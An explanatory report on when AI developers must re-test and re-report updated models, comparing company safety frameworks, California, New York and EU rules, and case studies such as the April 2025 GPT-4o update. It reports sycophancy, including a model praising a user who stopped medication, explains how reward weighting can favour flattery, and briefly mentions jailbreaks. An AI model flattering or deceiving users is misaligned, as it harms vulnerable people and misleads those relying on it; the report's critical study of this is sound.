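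| OpenAI, v2 (April 2025) | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Fixed levels of dangerous ability | Results for "major deployments" |
| Google, v3.0 (September 2025) | New capabilities or a material increase in performance | Not specified | None to the public |
| Google, v3.1 (April 2026) | The same, if it could also undermine the case for accepting the risk | Last checkpoint fully assessed | None to the public |

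Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had frameworks in 2025 that also relied on judgement to decide when to test. Amazon, whose framework was closest to Google's, promised to re-evaluate a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully enhance its underlying capabilities. Microsoft planned quick checks for signs of dangerous ability during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, with deeper tests for models that showed frontier capabilities. Meta monitored whether a model in development was doing better than the company expected for its class, and used the results to prompt further evaluations.

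xAI took another approach and set pass marks for deployment, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A pass mark settles which results are acceptable, but not which updates the company has to test again.

### What judgement gains and loses

The companies' best defence is that a precise number can still measure the wrong thing. A fourfold rise in effective compute might add little danger in one year and a great deal in another. Judgement also lets a company assign its experts to the models that worry it most. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and prefers to require a strong argument for safety. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. In the long term, it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must provide such assessments and whether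 their arguments are adequate.

Critics worry that companies can drop a commitment without anyone noticing. Steven Adler, for example, complained that OpenAI had not been clear about backing off its commitment to test fine-tuned models. Under the older rules, people could at least say when a company had broken one. Anthropic, for instance, admitted to missing a deadline by three days. It is hard to imagine a company making a similar admission under a rule that depends on whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

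The loss matters beyond the companies because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The paper also says that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under that policy, a test could lead to a pause as well as a report, so the timing of tests mattered more. In the 2026 version, Anthropic separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

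Still, outsiders lost less than it might seem when the compute thresholds were removed, because they could never check a fourfold rise in effective compute. Companies rarely publish even raw training compute, and the adjustment for better algorithms depends on internal tests. Anyone could check the fixed schedules, and Anthropic still has one for its Risk Reports. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.1 of Google's set no maximum time between full tests of a deployed model, so a long series of modest updates could go without one for as long as each company remained confident.

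These triggers for public releases are also mostly about capability, a gap that numerical thresholds would not have fixed. An update can make a model more willing to help with misuse, or more inclined to flatter users, without making it more capable. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more flattering without bringing it closer to a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks, so even a perfect measure of effective compute would not have triggered a new evaluation.

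## How laws define a covered model and a changed one

Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to follow legal rules, as well as their own, on when a model needs safety documentation. California, New York and the European Union each use a training compute threshold to decide which models their rules cover. They set no numerical threshold for when a change to a covered model requires a new report, so developers have much more room to dispute whether an update needs one than whether a new flagship model does.

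### Which models the laws cover

California's SB 53 sets an absolute threshold, defining a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks.

According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

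Every developer that deploys a frontier model must publish a transparency report giving the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details. This basic report need not mention safety tests. A large frontier developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. The developer can put all this in a system card.

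Even the longer report can fall short of full safety documentation, because the law requires it to cover only catastrophes. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, or loss of control. The report doesn't have to mention that a finance chatbot strays off topic, as GPT-4.1 did in SplxAI's tests.

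California's governor described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's amended RAISE Act, signed in March 2026 and effective January 1, 2027, follows SB 53 closely. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the act, sets the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later training toward it in the same way.

New York's original version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as any model distilled from one of those, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers dropped the cost test and the distillation clause.

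The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU thus uses a fixed amount of compute as a proxy for how a model compares with the most advanced ones.

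OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but it may have counted as one under California's SB 53, had the law been in force. Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much, as Nathan Lambert thought, it was well past California's threshold, and OpenAI would have had to publish a report regardless of how it described the model.

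### What a compute line catches and misses

Suppose a large developer trains a base model with 9.2 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold, and keeps training it after release. The table gives compute in units of 10^25 operations, so California's threshold is 10 and the EU's is 1.

| Version | Compute added | Total | Report due in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.5 | 9.7 | No |
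| First update | 0.2 | 9.9 | No |
| Second update | 0.2 | 10.1 | Yes, as a new frontier model |
| Third update | 3.0 | 13.1 | Only if "substantially modified" |

The second update may barely differ from the first, but it takes the model over the threshold. Because no earlier version was a frontier model, this one is most naturally a new frontier model, though the developer might object that it has only updated an old one. The third update involves fifteen times as much extra training, yet whether it needs a report depends on a phrase that nobody has defined. In the EU, the model is above that jurisdiction's threshold from the start.

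The most natural reading is that the total is counted separately for each line of descent. If the developer makes a chat version and a coding version from the same base and uses 0.5 on each, each version has a total of 9.7. Neither is a frontier model, although the developer has used 10.2 in all.

A compute threshold also becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If better algorithms give a 2.8-fold gain each year, as Anthropic estimated, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 3.6 × 10^25 a year later and about 1.3 × 10^25 two years later. Both amounts would be below California's threshold and above the EU's. An outdated model that used 2 × 10^26 operations would still count as a frontier model in California.

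A narrow model, such as one trained only on biological data, might also be dangerous yet fall outside the definition because it isn't a foundation model, however much compute went into it. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

A compute threshold still has advantages. Developers know roughly how large a training run will be before they start it, so they are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. They also cannot avoid it by calling the model a preview or pointing to a stronger secret one. The threshold is a reasonable way to choose which developers need a reporting system, but it does a poor job of identifying which of their updates matter.

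By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definition of a covered model so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Under the text archived by AGORA, the department must consider whether developers can work out early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify because SB 53 does not require developers to publish it.

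The department can only make recommendations to the legislature. If lawmakers raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, the law would again apply mainly to the largest models, but a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, even though it would be no safer than before.

### When somebody else does the extra training

A different company may do the extra training. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 0.2 × 10^25 of its own. The total is above California's threshold.

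Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. The start-up falls between these descriptions because it has changed the model itself.

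The start-up is probably not a frontier developer. Both states define a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up used about 2% of the total. A regulator could reply that the compute definition expressly includes the original training run. But on that reading, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a very large open model for an afternoon would owe a transparency report, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted.

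The EU sets a clearer, though indicative, threshold in guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The start-up would need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than sixteen times what it used.

### What "substantially modified" might mean

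In both states, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Neither law defines that phrase, and lawyers' guides have not clarified it. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), written six months after the law took effect, only repeats that the duty applies to "new or substantially modified" models. Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine do much the same for New York.

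A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill describes a transparency report "for each released model". This summary is closer to what critics of the AI companies want than the statute itself, which is worded more narrowly. The committee also noted that the bill did not set any particular standards for the disclosures.

California leaves large developers to define when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Each must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty. It can therefore choose a narrow test, but it must write the test down and follow it. The White House commitments required less than this for the term "significant".

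New York's wording is slightly stricter. California's frameworks must describe how a company "approaches" these subjects, while New York's must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither state requires smaller frontier developers to have a framework, so they have no test to follow.

A critic could argue for a broad reading because the definition of training compute lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other material modifications". If lawmakers considered ordinary fine-tuning material, it could easily be considered substantial too. Nearly every retrained version would then need a report.

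The narrower reading is more convincing. Lawmakers used a different word for the reporting duty, and "substantially modified enough" implies that some modifications are too small to count. The broad reading would also require a report each time a company retrained its chat model, even if only to correct its tone.

A company could judge whether a modification is substantial by how much training it added, how far capabilities rose, how differently the model behaves or how much the danger changed. The change in danger is the best guide, because large developers' reports are about catastrophic risk. A modification would then be substantial if it could change the conclusions of the last published assessment. A little extra training that made a model much better at finding security holes would count, but a large amount of training on poetry might not. The drawback is that an update could alter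 a model's everyday behaviour considerably and still not require a report.

Changes outside the weights are harder to classify. A developer that switches off the filter that blocks help with biological weapons could say that it has not modified the model, because the weights are the same. But both laws define an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs from inputs. That definition is arguably broad enough to include the filter, and switching it off could affect catastrophic risk more than months of training would.

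A modification that requires a new report may not require new tests. A large developer has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework. If the framework allows it to rely on the previous version's results, the new report could consist largely of old evidence. Whether a modified model is tested again can therefore still depend on the developer's own triggers for testing.

### When the EU treats a changed model as the same model

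Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider does to it after that, before or after release, is part of the same model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o would be one model, despite their different names, if they came from the same pre-training run, but two if OpenAI did a new large run for GPT-4.1.

Developers can make large changes without creating a new model, but their duties last for the model's whole life. The main guide to these duties is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety commitments, set out by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, apply only to models with systemic risk.

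A signatory gives the European AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a Model Report before placing a model on the market. The report describes the versions on offer and how their risks and safeguards differ. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions that many people use. A signatory therefore cannot leave out a widely used cheap version merely because a stronger one exists.

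The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. The code gives five examples:

- A condition that the company itself listed as defeating its case has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies in behaviour) or affordances (such as access to tools) have changed materially.
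- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better tests or other developments suggest that the old assessment was materially wrong.

These examples cover much more than retraining. One is an "increase in inference compute", meaning more computing power for each answer, as with OpenAI's "pro" setting for GPT-5. That setting would not necessarily have required an updated report, because a change requires one only if it undermines the case for accepting the risk.

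If a deliberate change requires an update, the company must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed version. It can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

The code also requires a signatory to send the AI Office an updated report every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. The signatory can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

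The public may see little of this, because signatories publish summaries of Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The EU's rules on assessing changed models are stricter than California's, but its publication requirements are weaker.

### How "similarly safe or safer" works

The code lets a company do less for a model that resembles one it has already assessed. In an invented example, a company has Large, Medium and Small models, all of which the EU treats as posing systemic risk, and wants to use Large as the "safe reference model".

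Large must first qualify by meeting three conditions. The company must have fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and given the AI Office its Model Report. The company must also know enough about Large's design and behaviour, and under the code, a company is presumed to know enough about its own models. Finally, the company must have no other reason to think Large's risks are unacceptable. A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can qualify without a Model Report.

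The company then compares each smaller model with Large, one risk at a time. Medium or Small is similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. The model scores no higher than Large on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
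3. The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The company has to allow a margin for measurement error and missing information. Suppose the benchmarks give these scores, where a higher score means more dangerous ability:

| Risk | Large | Medium | Small |
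|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 70 | 62 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks | 64 | 71 | 37 |
| Loss of control | 55 | 50 | 31 |
| Harmful manipulation | 58 | 54 | 42 |

Medium does not qualify for the cyberattack risk, perhaps because the company gave it extra training on code. It can still qualify for the other three risks, but not overall. The company must have independent outside evaluators test Medium's cyber capabilities, unless it cannot find any qualified ones. The six-monthly updates still apply if Medium is among the company's most capable models.

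Small has lower scores throughout, but it could still fail the third condition. Suppose Large refuses almost every request for help with a weapon, while simple jailbreaks get Small to comply. Small fails the condition if it is still capable enough for this to increase the risk materially, but its weaker refusals may not matter if it can't give an attacker useful help.

If Small qualifies for every risk, the company does not need to use outside evaluators for it, provide updates every six months or publish a summary. It must still give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it treats Small this way. One report can cover several models if their assessments depend on each other.

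This is a better version of the argument OpenAI made about GPT-4.1. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.1 with o3 on intelligence is relevant only to the second condition. Under the third condition, OpenAI would also have had to consider whether GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse than o3.

The clause also prevents a company from using an unreported new model as its reference, because the AI Office must first have that model's Model Report. Outsiders may never see the report, so the requirement helps the regulator much more than it helps customers or researchers.

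A company might try to use Large to exempt Medium, then Medium to exempt the next model, with a minor gain each time. The code probably prevents this, because a reference model needs a full assessment and a model that used the exemption has skipped parts of its assessment. If Large stops being a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

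OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, turns these rules into a procedure. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework, partly because that policy does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

If OpenAI retrains a model that it sells in the EU, it may first run a "lighter-touch" evaluation, which is quicker than a full assessment, to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or an updated Model Report. OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these checks, possibly when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks may have changed materially. Signatories to the EU code, by contrast, commit to running them at suitable points throughout a model's life.

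If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, it carries out a risk assessment and updates the report as appropriate. OpenAI's examples are a material change in capabilities from further post-training, a new use in its systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

Separately, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable frontier models. It gives three grounds for not doing so, which are close to the exceptions in the code but not identical:

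| Ground for skipping the update | EU code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the same | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| A successor is coming | The company will release a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to do so |
| The model is similarly safe or safer | For each identified systemic risk | Under the code's appendix |

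The differences in how the code and OpenAI define an unchanged model could matter if an update makes a model more willing to deceive its users but no more capable. The code would not let the company claim that the model is the same, because its propensities have changed, but OpenAI's wording might. This may be loose drafting, since OpenAI's document is a summary and cannot reduce its obligations as a signatory. The simplification is still odd, because many disputes about updates concern behaviour.

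The framework also contains no explicit test for when a model is "substantially modified", although California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they decide this. The framework's rules for updating reports apply only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI could argue that the lighter-touch checks and the Preparedness Framework, which covers updated deployments, together describe its approach. But a reader could not predict from this document whether OpenAI would publish a new transparency report for a particular update.

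### The argument over six-monthly reports

The industry objects to a fixed schedule because the passage of time has little to do with risk. A model may be no more dangerous six months later, and the experts who write the report could be testing a new model instead. Deadlines can also lead to rushed work, which is why Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024.

Under the exceptions, a company need not update the report on a model that is unchanged or that it is about to surpass, and it can reuse old results that are still valid. The schedule therefore mainly matters for models that have changed through a series of small updates, none important enough to require a new report by itself. Someone eventually has to review the combined effect of those updates, and setting a date is a simple way to ensure that happens.

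The exception for a coming successor is more questionable. A company that often releases better models may regularly have one less than a month away. The new model will get its own report, but people may keep using the old model for a long time. It would be safer to excuse a company only if it also planned to withdraw the old model.

### Guidance and enforcement in 2026

New York did the most visible work in 2026, mainly setting up its regulator. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September on the first full-time appointment to the office that will oversee the RAISE Act. The office opened its registration portal on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a covered company or product.

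A week later, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, and the office will publish a list of those that file. The list should settle which companies count as large frontier developers, but not which of their models or updates need reports.

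The office could settle that as well. Cooley notes that the office has broad power to make rules and can consider further reporting or publication requirements, a power that SB 53 does not give California's agencies. A New York rule on "substantially modified" would probably influence practice in California too, because the two laws use the same words and companies will want to publish one report for both.

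The penalties are modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Both states also require smaller frontier developers to report, but only large developers can be fined for failing to publish a required report.

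In the best-known accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI had published a system card for the model, so the dispute was about whether it had followed its framework, not about a missing report. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, though it admitted the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time. A dispute over "substantially modified" would probably reach a court in the same way, through a claim that a developer had not followed its own framework.

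## Updates and snapshots of a deployed model

California, New York and the EU can require a new report when a developer changes an existing model, mainly if the change affects the risk of a catastrophe. Most updates don't affect that risk. They make a chatbot friendlier, quicker or better at following instructions, and they reach many millions of people who never chose to switch models. In April 2025, one such update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

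### What an update can change

An update may change a model's weights, or only other parts of the system, such as the system prompt, the memory of earlier chats or the filters. An old test result remains valid if the update did not change what the test measured.

| What changes | Old results that mostly still hold | Old results to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through new post-training | Dangerous-capability results, as a rough guide, if the extra training was small | Refusals, jailbreaks, flattery and other behaviour |
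| System prompt | Tests of the model without a prompt | Tests of the app |
| Memory of past chats | Tests that begin with an empty conversation | Tests of long-term use |
| Filters and other safeguards | Tests of the model alone | Tests of the whole system |
| Tools, or a new product built on the model | Tests of chat answers | Tests of what the model does as an agent |
| Speed, with the same weights | Nearly all | Few, if any |

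OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of the GPT-4o episode, explains that during reinforcement learning the company rates answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. If OpenAI adds a signal or reweights the existing ones, the model learns to prefer different answers, and its old behaviour scores no longer apply.

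OpenAI ran the content tests for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that protect ChatGPT's users, so the scores stay valid whether filters are added or removed. The new version did worse than the previous ChatGPT model on sexual content (0.914 against 0.970), and OpenAI relied on an extra safeguard to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. Switching off that safeguard would leave users less protected without changing the scores.

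Changes to memory are easy to overlook. In June 2026, OpenAI began extending better personalisation in GPT-5.5 Instant to people on its free and cheapest plans, without changing the model's name. Free users' answers drew on a reduced set of their past chats. A year earlier, OpenAI had found that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A test that starts with an empty conversation would not detect flattery made worse by memory.

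Developers sometimes release a new product that runs on an existing model. On September 29, 2026, for example, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. That was sensible, because an agent that works unattended can do things that a chatbot answering one question cannot.

Businesses can stay on a dated snapshot, but most people who use ChatGPT get whichever version OpenAI currently offers under a given name.

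### GPT-4 in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which they could do because OpenAI offered both to developers as snapshots. The March version correctly answered whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%. The share of coding answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%.

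Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the prime test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the drop in accuracy could come from a change in the model's default guess. They had a similar objection to the coding result. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as written, and the test did not check whether the code itself was correct.

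Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with both primes and composites and reported that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The decline was therefore real, but much smaller than first reported. The researchers attributed it partly to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

The coding result mattered to customers even if GPT-4 was as good at programming as before, because software that ran the model's answers directly would have stopped working after the change. An update can therefore matter to the people who depend on a model without changing what the model can do, and the GPT-4o update mattered in this way to far more people.

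### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each, it post-trained the model again, combining many small adjustments it had tested separately. It described its safety testing in public system cards for "big new launches". It expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively.

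The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

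Changes that are harmless one at a time can be harmful in combination. In an invented example, a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted total.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
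|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Suppose the developer considers three changes that each shift ten points of weight from the main signal to approval. Any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead, so all three pass when the developer tests them separately. But any two together put the flattering answer ahead. Only a test for flattery on the finished model would reveal the problem.

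OpenAI tested the finished model, and the standard evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. People seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It decided to release the model based on the good test results, despite the expert testers' impressions.

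The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would score well on that measure.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the model's flattery was clearly a problem, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

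Meanwhile, users had posted some alarming replies from ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists several, including praise for a plan to sell "shit on a stick". When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. Another user reported that after an hour's conversation the model insisted the user was a divine messenger. These individual reports don't show how common such replies were. But OpenAI's first post about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a rare fault could reach a lot of vulnerable people.

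In that first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and gave few details. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published anything at all. In the longer account, published on May 2, OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers and that this was "the wrong call". This disclosure was unusually frank but came after the damage. In a late July brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had still not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them. It also asked who had authorised the update and what scores the update had needed to reach.

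### Why the usual safety tests missed it

The companies' capability triggers would not have caught the flattery, and a system card limited to severe risks would not have shown it either.

The rest of OpenAI's safety testing had a similar gap. The tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Those tests mainly measure whether a model refuses when it should. In April, the model gave harmful encouragement to people who had asked for nothing prohibited, so it often had no request to refuse.

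Georgetown Law notes that ten days before the update, OpenAI had dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks it tests for under its Preparedness Framework. Keeping it would probably not have helped, because a model's ability to persuade people is different from its tendency to agree with what they already think.

The fault was foreseeable, however. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. Georgetown Law points to two publicly available sets of sycophancy tests that OpenAI could have used.

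A full system card published on April 25 with all of OpenAI's scores would have shown mostly good results. It would have helped only if it had disclosed the testers' doubts, or if someone outside the company had noticed that a test for sycophancy was missing and asked about it before the rollout.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It also wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

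The GPT-5 card of August 2025 included a test of flattery but had a gap in mental health. On October 3, after working with more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days after the update, compares the new version with the one from August 15.

OpenAI created two tests for this update, one for emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT) and one for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. It then ran them on the August version too. For the GPT-5.1 addendum, published in November, OpenAI repeated both tests on the two older versions and on GPT-5.1 Instant. Higher scores are better.

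| Version | Published | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 15 | October | 0.507 | 0.273 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 3 | October | 0.976 | 0.926 |
| GPT-5 Instant, August 15 | November | 0.688 | 0.251 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 3 | November | 0.986 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November | 0.945 | 0.883 |

The August version gave acceptable answers in only about a quarter of the mental health conversations. OpenAI had chosen hard cases that its existing models handled badly, so ordinary conversations would have gone much better. Still, this version was in use for seven weeks, and a report published on August 15 could not have revealed the weakness because the test did not yet exist. People noticed the flattery in April within a weekend, but a model can mishandle rare conversations with people in crisis for much longer before anyone notices.

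At this scale, even rare kinds of conversation can involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April, that would be about 350,000 people a week. The company warned that such cases are hard to detect and that its estimates might change significantly. It decided to add both new tests to its standard safety testing for future releases.

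The two tests were useful almost immediately. The November addendum showed that GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI introduced as more conversational than its earlier chat model, did slightly worse than the October version on both. Early measurements from live use were mixed and had wide margins of error. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating emotional reliance further. Readers may disagree with that decision, but they had these results on the day of the launch.

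The table also shows that comparing scores from different documents is unreliable. The same August model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in October and 0.688 sixteen days later. Its jailbreak results differed even more, with scores between 0.926 and 0.967 on four categories of the StrongReject test in October and 0.683 overall in November. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. A short report on an update is therefore much more informative if the developer reruns the old version alongside the new one, as OpenAI did here.

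### Point releases in 2026

OpenAI's documentation in 2026 ranged from a few lines of release notes to a card of nearly thirty pages. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5 and updated it twice within two months without changing its name. In release notes quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, OpenAI described the May 28 version as easier to read and "more natural in everyday conversations". Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) describes the June version as better at recognising the user's goal, following complex instructions and finding local results.

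Neither description mentions safety, but the scores that OpenAI included in its August report show some large changes:

| Test (higher is better) | May 5 version | May 28 version | June 24 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 |

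The May update was apparently about style, but it came with a big improvement in the handling of sexual content. The June update greatly improved the handling of self-harm, while some other scores fell, perhaps partly because of noise. The hate scores are consistent with a test of only 57 prompts, in which case the drop from 1.000 to 0.965 means two bad answers.

Most of these changes were improvements, which is a fair reason not to worry much about the missing reports. But users could not have known that from the release notes, at least as Thurrott and Tech Dev Notes present them. Neither account includes the known limitations that OpenAI had promised in 2025 to explain. The August report appeared on the day OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant.

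That report runs to 28 pages and covers new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna for ChatGPT. It is a good example of reusing old evidence openly, because OpenAI gave its reasons for each decision and readers can dispute them. OpenAI reran most of its biological risk tests. It skipped one of the three tests for the Critical level because the other two had already come out below the threshold, so under its majority rule the third could not change the result. It ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final versions and explained that it had added no new training to advance cyber skills after that point. It did not rerun its AI self-improvement tests, reasoning that Sol's general abilities were similar to those of the July version.

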